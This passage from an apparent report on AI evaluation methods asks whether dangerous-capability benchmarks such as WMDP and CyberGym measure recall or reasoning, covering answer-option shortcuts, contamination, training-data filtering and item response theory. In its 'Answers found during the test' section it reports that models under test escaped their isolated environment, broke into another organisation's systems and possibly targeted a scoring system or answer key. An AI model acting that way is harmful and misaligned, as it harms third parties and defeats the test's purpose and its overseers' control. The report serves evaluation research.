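O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on unfiltered text, and removing the questions lowered its score from 52.8% on the full set to 43.2% on the robust questions. It scored 73.3% on the removed questions. A model that they trained without text related to hazardous biology scored 49.1% on the removed questions, 24 points below the unfiltered model. This suggests that those questions did require some biology, and that the unfiltered model had earned at least some of the almost ten points it lost. On both the removed and the robust questions,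 the filtered model's lead over chance was about half the unfiltered model's.

### When guessing from the options takes knowledge

Even without seeing the question, a model can use knowledge to guess from the options. In the apple example, option C mentions damaged cells, oxygen and brown pigments, so a model that knows about browning fruit could work out the hidden question and then answer it. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four models on three general datasets in *Artifacts or Abduction*. In 11 of 12 cases, models that couldn't see the question did better than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. The researchers found no evidence that memorization alone explained this, and saw that models could sometimes reconstruct the question.

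Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, studied how newer models choose answers without seeing the questions. They gave twelve models only the options from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects), and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers then sorted the reasoning that three of the models wrote for 180 ARC answers. The models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, noticed what the options had in common and guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones.

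Models also used crude cues in the answer options. One ARC question asks which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer guessed correctly.

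Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. They treat the reasoning as soft evidence, although it passed three checks, including one for whether it mentioned cues they had planted in the options. If the reasoning is roughly accurate, WMDP-Bio Robust probably excludes some questions that models answered with real knowledge of biology. The subset is useful for checking whether a result depends on easily guessed questions, but a lower score on it doesn't measure how much of the original score came from guessing.

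### Scoring each answer on its own

The cloze format prevents the model from comparing options. The evaluator gives the model the question and one candidate answer at a time, and records the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer. For an answer with n tokens, the score is the average log-probability, (1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens). The evaluator scores all four answers this way and counts the one with the highest score as the model's choice. Without the division by n, long answers would almost always score lower than short ones, because each extra token lowers the total.

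Some questions make no sense without their answer options. "Which of these fruits browns fastest?" can't be answered without the list of fruits, and "All of the above" refers to options that are no longer there. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find 197 such questions in the biology set and removed them, leaving 1,076.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored at about chance on those 1,076 questions but about 34% on the 868 robust multiple-choice questions. The nine points above chance may come from comparing options rather than from knowing the answers. In another experiment, they adjusted the models' internal activity to draw out correct answers. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not in the cloze format, and they suspect that the adjustment brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

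Cloze scoring can rank a correct answer in unusual wording below a wrong one that sounds more natural. Dividing the score by answer length can also favour long answers, whose later words are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. More importantly for the question of recall, the model cannot write anything before the evaluator scores the answer. The format therefore suits facts that a model has directly linked to the question, and would underrate a model that needed several written steps to reach the answer.

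### Replacing the right answer

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) propose replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" to separate reasoning from memorization in any subject. They argue that the new correct option has no connection with the question's wording or topic, so a model can't find it by association.

They applied it to 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from UNED-Access 2024, a set of Spanish university-entrance questions that has never been public. Both sets were available in English and Spanish. They gave the models no worked examples and didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. Across the sixteen models in their results, accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on UNED-Access. These are relative falls, so a drop from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. The table gives the English MMLU results for six of the models.

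| Model | Original questions | "None of the other answers" correct | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models whose scores fell most rely most on memory. As evidence, they note that the two models built to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, lost the least on English MMLU, and that scores fell less on the private test than on the public one.

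The rest of the table fits that conclusion less well. Llama-2-7B-Chat is an old and weak model, yet its relative fall is almost the same as o3-mini's. Its lead over chance was small to begin with and shrank from 15 points to 4, while o3-mini's shrank from 64 to 40. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is also far below the 25% that random guessing would give, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues expected this, because "none of the others" is seldom the right answer in the exams that models have seen. But avoiding one phrase doesn't show whether the model reasoned about the other three options.

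The evidence of memorization from translated tests is also weak. Sánchez Salido and colleagues argue that memorization should make scores fall more in a test's original language. On average, scores fell slightly more in translation on both tests (58.4% against 56.9% for MMLU, and 50.2% against 49.8% for UNED-Access).

### A missing answer or an unpopular option?

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU with two versions of the substitution, this time asking for step-by-step reasoning. When "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, accuracy fell by 30–50%. When it replaced a wrong answer, scores stayed close to the originals. Models therefore do badly when they have to choose the phrase, but its presence alone has little effect.

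Training can remove much of the fall in scores that occurs when "None of the above" is the correct answer. Tam and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3 8B on questions that included this option, sometimes as the correct answer and sometimes as a wrong one, and another version without such questions. When "None of the above" was correct, the first version scored 57.7% and the second 28.5%. On ordinary questions they scored almost the same, 63.6% and 63.2%. Because the training recovered 29 points while hardly improving the model at the subject matter, most of the original fall can't have come from missing knowledge. The training also made the model too ready to choose "None of the above", and when that option was wrong, the first version scored 54.7% while the second scored 64.1%.

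People also do worse when the correct answer is "None of the above". Tam and colleagues cite a study in which this change lowered students' average score from 61.4% to 41.8%. That is a relative fall of about a third, which is within the range Tam and colleagues found for models, so a fall of this size is weak evidence of memorization.

Another explanation is that models choose the best available option, whether or not it is correct. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) reports that accuracy fell steeply under an earlier version of the substitution. Even when the prompt included examples in which "None of the above" was right, accuracy stayed at or below 48.5% for every model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

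Choosing the best available option is sometimes reasonable. One question cited by Tam and colleagues asks what to call an unborn animal that has developed its basic structure, and the answer is "a fetus". Without that option, a knowledgeable person might choose "an embryo" as close enough. Tam and colleagues therefore excluded such questions, and judged that the substitution suited 73% of science and engineering questions but only 50% of social science questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed questions whose existing options clashed with the new option and kept about 95% of MMLU. Some of the score drops they report may come from questions that no longer had a clear answer.

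A high score after the substitution doesn't prove reasoning either. A model that has stored the fact about enzymes and apples can detect that none of the remaining options mentions them and choose "None of the other answers". It could also reject each option with a separate stored fact, such as that mould takes days to grow. Likewise, in the vinegar calculation from the first section, a model that has memorized "2.2 grams" could detect that the figure is missing without doing any arithmetic.

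### Looking inside the model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, combine the substitution with measurements of models' internal activity. Their study covers 24 general benchmarks, but they ran the substitution on only two, SciQ (school science) and MathQA (mathematical word problems), with six models. Scores fell by a median of 34.6 percentage points when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer and 1.2 points when it was added as a wrong option. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the fall for some models on MathQA, but the fall on SciQ remained large for all six.

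Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that models depend on finding the original answer among the options. But they can't rule out that the models were avoiding the phrase because, unlike Tam and colleagues, they didn't train the models on the new format.

The internal measurements could in principle avoid this problem, because they don't alter the options. Wang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three models just before the models answered, and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the correct option from that activity. The probe should succeed if the model retrieves the answer directly, but may fail if the model still has to work it out in writing. The researchers tried this on SciQ and BioMixQA (biomedical facts), which they class as knowledge tests, and on MathQA and LogiQA (logic problems), which they class as reasoning tests.

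The probe did well on the knowledge tests. For Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, it did little better on the reasoning tests than always naming the most common answer letter. The contrast was less clear for Qwen2.5, where the probe beat that baseline by 22 points on BioMixQA and 18 on LogiQA. A probe can also fail because the model doesn't know the answer, however much the model writes. Wang and colleagues claim only an association between the type of test and the internal pattern.

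Only one of the internal analyses covered all 24 benchmarks, and it looked only at how one model, Qwen2.5-7B, processed the questions before answering. Knowledge and reasoning tests did not differ significantly on one of its measures, the share of internal values close to zero in the early layers. Adding "Answer:" to the end of every question changed the order of the benchmarks on that measure. So far, an evaluator can't use these measurements to determine whether a model recalled the answer to a particular question.

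### What a fall in score can expose

If a model's score falls when the answer options are changed or removed, the model may have used a shortcut, memorized the question and its answer, or reasoned poorly. Evaluators need different comparisons to distinguish these causes.

Shortcuts are the easiest to confirm because an evaluator can make the options equally long and specific and see whether the score falls, much as Balepur and colleagues did when they replaced the car engine with a gas stove. Options-only scores can help evaluators find possible shortcuts, but they also include guesses that draw on knowledge.

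Rewording can reveal that a model has memorized a question and its answer, but a cloze test can't, because the model will give the memorized answer the highest probability after the familiar question. Replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" may reveal memorization, but a model can pass by detecting that the memorized answer is missing, or fail because it tends to avoid that phrase.

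The clearest test of reasoning is to change the problem itself, as with the smaller amount of baking soda. Hiding or replacing the answer options leaves the problem unchanged. A lower score after those changes is weak evidence about reasoning unless the evaluator also knows that the model has the necessary facts and does not tend to avoid the new option.

The evidence here on dangerous capabilities is mainly about shortcuts and covers only biology. The length counts, the options-only audit and the cloze subset all use WMDP's biology questions, so the 46% figure can't be applied to its chemistry or cybersecurity questions. The results on "None of the other answers" and the internal probes come from general exams, school science, mathematics and logic. Many WMDP biology questions ask for single facts, as SciQ's do, so a large fall is likely there too. That wouldn't be reassuring, because someone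 looking for a hazardous fact would ask for it directly, without giving the model any options.

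## Has the model seen the answers or the underlying facts in training?

A model that gets an item right with or without the answer options may have seen that item during training, or it may have seen only papers and textbooks that contain the answer. For the question about why a cut apple turns brown, the training data might include a web page with both the question and its answer. The model could then repeat the answer, so getting it right wouldn't show what else it knows about fruit. If the training data included only an article on enzymes and browning, a correct answer would show that the model had learned a fact, which is what a knowledge test should detect.

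Contamination here means that the training data include test items or their solutions. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, also count "derivative" contamination, where the training data include an item's source material but not the item itself. They distinguish the two by asking whether keeping the test private would have prevented the exposure. Privacy would have kept out a copied, translated or paraphrased item, but not the published paper the item was based on. They consider derivative contamination endemic in fields such as cybersecurity, where the correct answers have to be public before anyone can use them in a test.

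Training on the source material invalidates some tests but not others, depending on what they are meant to measure. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only when it lets a model earn its score without using the ability being tested. A model that learned WMDP's biology answers from published papers has the knowledge that WMDP is meant to measure. If a test is meant to measure problem-solving, though, training on a paper that contains the solution inflates the score just as training on a leaked test question would.

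Developers can look for leaked items by searching the training data for strings of words from the test, but this misses paraphrases. Angulo and colleagues cite a study in which a model with 13 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on tests after training on reworded versions of the test items. Outsiders can't search training data that are kept secret, but they can compare the test's publication date with the model's training cutoff.

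### Comparing old and new items

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) uses the training cutoff, the date after which no text entered a model's training data, as a natural experiment. The researchers divided coding problems into those published before and after the cutoffs of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models had probably seen only the older problems. If a model does much better on those, contamination is one possible reason.

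The newer problems may also be harder, which evaluators can check by giving both sets to people. Suppose models correctly answer 60% of the older problems and 45% of the newer ones, while people who haven't seen the solutions correctly answer 50% and 48%. If the people's 2-point drop is a fair measure of the extra difficulty, 13 points of the models' 15-point drop remain unexplained.

If one model and one person each attempt 100 older and 100 newer items, and their mistakes are independent, the 13-point gap has a standard error of about 10 points and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 items in each group, the standard error would be about 3 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

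Even a reliable gap of 13 points wouldn't prove that the items had leaked, because some of the newer items may depend on facts that nobody knew before the cutoff. A model that had never seen any of the test would fail those items, while people who keep up with the field might not. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by sorting the newer items by the age of the facts they test. If models do worse on new questions about long-known facts, such as why apples turn brown, they probably benefited from having seen the older items. If they do worse only on questions about new facts, such as the properties of an apple variety introduced last month, they were probably relying on stored facts. The lower score in that case wouldn't show that they reason badly, because reasoning needs facts too.

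A model may keep the same score on new items without reasoning, because the items may follow a familiar template, like the vinegar problem with different numbers. Angulo and colleagues call this distributional contamination. They recommend that evaluators decide in advance how to vary the names, numbers and irrelevant details, then report scores on both the original and altered items.

### CyberGym

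Old hacking challenges are especially likely to have public solutions, because players often post write-ups after a competition. Cybench takes all its challenges from such competitions, and it has only 40, too few for a useful comparison by date. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, built from 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects. Several developers, including Anthropic, have reported CyberGym results in their system cards.

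The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs and looking for crashes. In CyberGym's main task, the model gets the program's code from before the flaw was repaired and a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. Working as an agent, it must produce an input that triggers the flaw. A program then runs that input on the old and repaired versions, and the attempt succeeds if only the old one crashes.

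The code and the flaw reports may be in models' training data, so Wang and colleagues compared each model's success on flaws disclosed before and after its training cutoff. They did this for the four models with more than 50 flaws disclosed after the cutoff.

| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
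| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had a limited impact. The figures make a very large effect unlikely. If each model had kept its earlier success rate, the four would have had about 36 successes in total on the newer items. They had 32, and GPT-4.1 accounts for the whole shortfall.

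But the samples are too small to rule out a substantial effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result is compatible with a true fall of six percentage points, half its earlier success rate. GPT-4.1's success rate fell by about two fifths, and a difference that large would arise by chance in slightly more than one in ten comparisons.

There was also no human control, so a fall in scores could be hidden if the newer flaws happened to be easier. The two groups could plausibly differ in difficulty because most of the older flaws came from an existing collection, while the team gathered 139 recent ones itself. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of about five hours for an expert to reproduce a known flaw, so a human control with 100 older and 100 newer flaws would take about 1,000 hours.

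Wang and colleagues also argue that the low scores point to reasoning, since the steps needed to trigger a flaw aren't public. Low scores do rule out that the models had memorized working inputs for most of the test, but they don't show how the models solved the items they got right. A model with only four successes on newer items also provides little data for a comparison.

Better evidence comes from flaws that nobody had reported. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the latest versions of 431 projects without telling them what to look for. GPT-5 found 22 new flaws that the team could confirm, and GPT-4.1 found seven, including four that GPT-5 also found. Neither these flaws nor their solutions could have been in the training data. The models may still have recognised familiar patterns, because many flaws of this kind result from a missing check on the size or value of an input.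 But the models also had to produce an input that reached the faulty code and crashed the program, which is hard by recalling a similar case alone.

Comparing a model's scores on flaws from before and after its training cutoff stops working as models are updated. CyberGym's most recent flaw dates from 21 April 2025, so a model with a later cutoff has no newer flaws to attempt. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 920 flaws from 139 projects, which also tests whether models can find and repair flaws. An automated process turns public records of flaws into test items, which should make it easier to add recent ones.

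### Answers found during the test

An agent can also find the answer during the test. The fix for a software flaw may be in the project's version history, or the solution may be on a website the agent can reach. This can affect new items as much as old ones, so comparing items by date can't detect it. Angulo and colleagues recommend isolating the agent from the network and reading the log of its actions.

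Isolation can fail too. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into another organisation's systems. Angulo and colleagues report that accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. OpenAI first said they had, while an independent investigation concluded that the attack targeted the scoring system.

Published results seldom include enough detail to rule out all of these problems. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders check 41 documents for any discussion of five kinds of contamination: leaked items, source material, outcomes that became known before the cutoff, familiar templates and answers found during the test. Seven organisations had released 21 of the documents, and the other 20 were evaluation papers. No document discussed all five kinds. The coders often disagreed about when a category applied,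 so the more detailed counts are less reliable.

### New results in biology

A biology test can avoid leaked answers by using unpublished results. OpenAI's Bio-Probe, described in the first section, asks a model to predict the outcomes of 21 experiments that academics had kept private. Once the results are public and a new model has trained on them, the same questions test whether it remembers them.

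With private results alone, an evaluator can only measure how well models predict experiments they haven't read about. To estimate how much models gain from having read about an experiment, the evaluator would also need similar experiments published before the training cutoff, and biologists' predictions for both sets of experiments.

### Removing the facts from training

O'Brien and colleagues changed the training data directly, whereas comparisons by date rely on whatever the data happened to contain. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, which also produced the robust and cloze versions of WMDP's biology questions, they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed text about dual-use biology (research that could be used for good or harm) from some of the training sets. The models had the same design and trained on the same amount of text, so O'Brien and colleagues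 can attribute differences in their scores to the filtering.

To build the filter, the team had a language model extract a list of 6,178 technical terms from the scientific papers that accompany WMDP. The "strong" filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. That was about 8% of the web documents in the main stage of training (500 billion tokens) and 9% of the documents in a shorter final stage that had more scientific text. The "weak" filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to restore some of the flagged documents.

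The table shows the scores on WMDP's biology questions and on four general tests. Guessing would give 25% on both WMDP versions.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP biology, robust multiple choice | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| WMDP biology, cloze | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 45% | 43% | 45% |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 76% | 76% | 77% |
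| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47% | 47% | 54% |
| HellaSwag (likely next event) | 56% | 56% | 56% |

Filtering lowered both WMDP scores but had little effect on most of the general tests. LAMBADA's seven-point rise under the weak filter shows that a change in training data can move a score for reasons unrelated to biology. But O'Brien and colleagues got similar WMDP results from all four combinations of filters they tried (34–37% on the multiple-choice questions and 24–27% on the cloze version), so a chance effect of training is unlikely to explain the drop.

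The filters might also have removed practice exam questions, leaving the models less familiar with the multiple-choice format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered and weak-filter models further training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any with blocked terms. Both models gained about two points on the robust WMDP questions, but the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points because the filtered model knew less about the subject.

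This experiment can't separate the effect of leaked questions from that of source material, though. A web page with WMDP questions would probably have included several blocked terms, so the filter would have removed it along with the scientific papers. The filter also removed harmless biology, which may have included explanations and worked examples as well as isolated facts.

### Giving the facts back

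A second test avoids leaked questions by using new ones. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of papers related to hazardous biology. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test both closed-book, with only the question and options, and open-book, with the abstract as well.

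The filtered model scored close to chance on the closed-book test. When given the abstract, it did almost as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may exist because models do best when they can combine stored knowledge with the text they are given.

Removing the relevant text from training lowered the score, and supplying a relevant passage restored most of it. The filtered model could still read a biology abstract and pick out the answer, so its score fell because it lacked the facts. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that closed-book questions of this kind measure recall, at least in models of this size.

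The open-book result isn't evidence of reasoning, because the questions were designed to be easy for anyone who had the abstract. An open-book test of reasoning would supply the facts and leave the model to combine them. For the vinegar problem, the passage could give the two molar masses and the one-to-one ratio, and the model would still have to work out that the acid runs out first. If a model solved the problem only with the book open, the evaluator would know that it had lacked facts. If it failed even with the passage, the evaluator could rule out missing facts as the explanation.

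The open-book result also means that a model's lack of knowledge offers little protection if it can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the source directly, so the model might add little. Their point is fair for passages that make the answer obvious, but weaker for technical papers that a novice couldn't follow, because the model could help a good deal with reading them.

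### Would a larger model work out what was removed?

The filtered models were small and not very capable. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them after 550 billion tokens, did not train them as chatbots, and tested them on single answers without a long chain of thought. Such models had little chance of deriving a missing fact from the ordinary biology they still learned, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger model would do so.

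*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether unsafe abilities could emerge from training data that a filter had approved. It cites research in which language models were surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from evidence in their training data. Larger models may also learn more from each example, in which case a filter would have to catch more of the relevant text. The review also leaves open how well filtering can limit abilities like offensive hacking, which are closely tied to useful ones like defensive cybersecurity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, and researchers don't yet fully understand how training data gives rise to particular abilities.

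If a model trained on filtered text still answers correctly, it may have read something the filter missed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes had knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data, such as basic French, and that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. If a large model trained on filtered text scored high on WMDP, evaluators would therefore have to search the remaining documents for the answers before crediting the model with working them out.

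## What does the pattern of easy and hard questions show?

Outsiders can use existing results to compare the questions that models usually get right with those they usually get wrong. The hard questions should mostly concern obscure facts if the test measures recall, and mostly take many steps to solve if it measures reasoning. Training a model from scratch without certain facts is another way to investigate, but it is expensive, and outsiders can't do it with a commercial model.

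This comparison requires a good measure of how hard each question is. The share of models that answer a question correctly is a poor measure, because it depends on which models took the test. A question that 30% of weak models answer correctly may be easier than one that 40% of strong models answer correctly. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with this by estimating the test takers' ability and the questions' properties together.

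### How item response theory works

For a multiple-choice question, a common version of IRT gives the probability P of a correct answer as

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, and the other three letters describe the question:

- b is its difficulty, the ability at which a test taker has an even chance of success, leaving guessing aside.
- a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises around that point.
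- c is the chance that a test taker with very low ability gets it right. For four equally tempting options, it is 0.25.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) is one of several recent papers that fit this formula to language models' answers.

Suppose a four-option question has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5. For a model with an ability of 0, the exponent is 1.5 and exp(1.5) is 4.48, so P = 0.25 + 0.75/5.48, or about 0.39. A model with an ability of 1 has a probability of 0.625, midway between guessing and certainty, and a model with an ability of 2 has a probability of 0.86. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the probabilities for abilities of 0 and 2 would be 0.53 and 0.72, and the question would distinguish those two models much less well.

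An evaluator estimates these numbers from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, with ones for correct answers and zeros for wrong ones. A program finds the abilities and question properties that best explain the table. Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Researchers usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A difficulty of 1 therefore means that a question is hard for this group of models, and the same question would have a lower difficulty for a stronger group.

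A model that knows no biology can beat 25% on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest option. If the evaluator still fixes the guessing level, c, at 0.25, the extra correct answers will lower the program's estimates of the questions' difficulty. Land and Bikel note that c can also fall below the chance level, when most models choose the same wrong option.

*Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same percentage score can get different ability estimates if their mistakes fall on questions with different discrimination. The formula also assumes that a single ability drives the answers to every question, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) says evaluators need to check this. A test that mixes recall with reasoning may well break that assumption, because a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

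### What makes a question hard

Difficulty alone can't separate recall from reasoning, because the formula doesn't take a question's content into account. Suppose one question is who came second in a village baking contest in 1931. Another is who is second youngest if Anna is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cara and Cara is older than Dan. Hardly any model will have stored the baker's name, so the first question is hard even though it needs no working. Most models will solve the second, although it takes several comparisons. A similar puzzle about forty people might have the same difficulty as the baking question, even though the puzzle tests reasoning and the baking question tests recall.

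Evaluators can learn more by trying to predict difficulty from the features of the questions. The psychologist Gerhard Fischer proposed a way to do this, the linear logistic test model, which treats difficulty as a weighted sum. With two features, the number of steps and whether the question depends on a rare fact, it becomes

b = b₀ + w₁ × (steps − 1) + w₂ × rare

where "rare" is 1 for a rare fact and 0 for a common one. The weights w₁ and w₂ show how much each feature adds to the difficulty. Here are two imaginary tests, each with four kinds of question:

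| Kind of question | Difficulty in test A | Difficulty in test B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common facts, one step | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Common facts, three steps | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Rare fact, one step | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Rare fact, three steps | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Both tests contain the same four difficulties, so a list of difficulties wouldn't distinguish them. In test A, two extra steps add 0.8 and a rare fact adds 2.4, so w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 2.4. Rarity accounts for most of the difficulty, which suggests that the test mainly measures recall. In test B, two extra steps add 2.4 and a rare fact adds only 0.8 (w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 0.8), which suggests that it mainly measures reasoning. The evaluator can check these weights on a new question. A two-step question about a rare fact should have a difficulty of 1.3 in test A and 0.5 in test B.

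Real questions are rarely so well balanced, because rare facts tend to come up in long, technical questions. If rarity and the number of steps always rise together, no calculation can separate their effects on difficulty. Test writers can avoid this by including one-step questions about rare facts and multi-step questions about common ones. The number of steps is also usually a person's estimate, and what is hard for people may not be hard for models. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "differential item functioning" for items that unintentionally favour one group of test takers.

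Extra steps can make a question harder without requiring better reasoning. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an exercise that contains ten simple additions and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If a model gets each sum right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will pass the exercise about 60% of the time.

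Zhou and colleagues applied the idea of explaining difficulty to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. They wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, most running from 0 to 5 and above. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences, and others cover abilities such as logical and quantitative reasoning. One measures how unlikely a question is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet. GPT-4o rated the questions, and its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people. The team says the linear logistic test model in particular inspired its approach. But the team estimates each AI model's ability from that model's results alone, so adding new models doesn't change the existing estimates.

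A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. Across 15 models, ability on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Models that write long chains of thought, including small ones, were better at quantitative and logical reasoning. A varied enough set of questions can therefore separate recall from reasoning.

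The ratings also predicted results on individual questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on them and tested it on pairs of questions, one that a model had answered correctly and one that it hadn't. The program gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success in about 84% of pairs, or 75% for benchmarks it had not been trained on. Random choice would give 50%. The ratings therefore capture something about the models and are more than an opinion about the questions. However, a scale named for reasoning may also measure other things, since several of the scales rise and fall together. The most accurate model in the study was OpenAI's o1, and the questions came from sources such as law-school entrance exams, mathematics and medicine. An evaluator would need to rate VCT or ProtocolQA in the same way to learn what makes their questions hard.

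### Counting parts of molecules

In chemistry, researchers can control more precisely how much working a question needs, because a program can calculate how complex a molecule is. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 open-weight models on 5,111 questions about 849 molecules. The models had to count features such as rings, say which atoms form them, or design a molecule with given features. A program calculates the correct answers from the molecule's structure, so a model is unlikely to have read them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on its high reasoning setting, scored 47.5%.

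The ten best models did worse at counting as the molecules grew more complex. They did worse still when a question asked for several counts at once, but much of that drop comes from needing every count to be right. A model that gets a single count right 80% of the time should get five counts all right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The best models all did better than this calculation predicts, so each count was no harder when a question asked for more of them.

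Familiarity also affected the models' performance. Chemists write molecules as strings of letters and symbols called SMILES, and one molecule can have many valid strings. All ten models did worse when Bartmann and colleagues used less conventional strings for the same molecules. Some of those strings require an extra step to interpret, but others only change the order of the atoms or the numbering of the rings. The models were also worse at designing molecules whose requested features seldom occur together.

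Bartmann and colleagues found some evidence that the models do work through the structure. Models that could count a feature could usually also locate it, which a memorized count would not let them do. The best models lost only about 5–30% of their accuracy when they had to give the location as well.

The fall in scores on complex molecules is harder to interpret. A complex molecule takes more working out, but it may also be rarer in training data, and the model has a longer string to keep track of. *QCBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for chemical calculations, with all 24 models doing worse as the 350 problems became more complex. Rarity could explain part of that decline too if the harder problems also use less familiar formulas.

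Neither set tests chemical-weapons knowledge. A model can answer most of WMDP's chemistry questions from stored facts, so the number of steps may matter much less there.

### When every model gets the question right

IRT can't give a definite difficulty to a question that every model answers correctly, because any sufficiently low value fits the data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula for how much information a question gives about a model's ability. When guessing plays no part, the formula is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. With a discrimination of 1.5, a question that a model has an even chance of getting right provides 0.56 units of information, while one that it gets right 98% of the time provides 0.04. An evaluator would need about thirteen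 of the easier questions to learn as much as from one even-chance question.

Most of the questions in a benchmark can therefore be redundant. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied item response theory (IRT) to results from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks that test whether models behave safely. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each model were enough to estimate its full score.

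Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly come to score near the top on all the publicly described biological-risk benchmarks, including those designed to measure practical laboratory skill.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues examined individual tasks in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND. They combined IRT with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks to examine what AI can do now that it could not do before. They found that many tasks are no longer informative, but a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates the models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

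Gains concentrated on harder questions are more worrying than a rising average, which could come from just a few more correct answers to easy questions. But once models have mastered the easy questions, any further gain has to come from harder ones. The concentration is therefore partly a result of saturation, and by itself it is weak evidence of whether the models have gained facts or become better at solving problems. The link to real-world risk is also a theory about the tasks, which the models' scores can't confirm.

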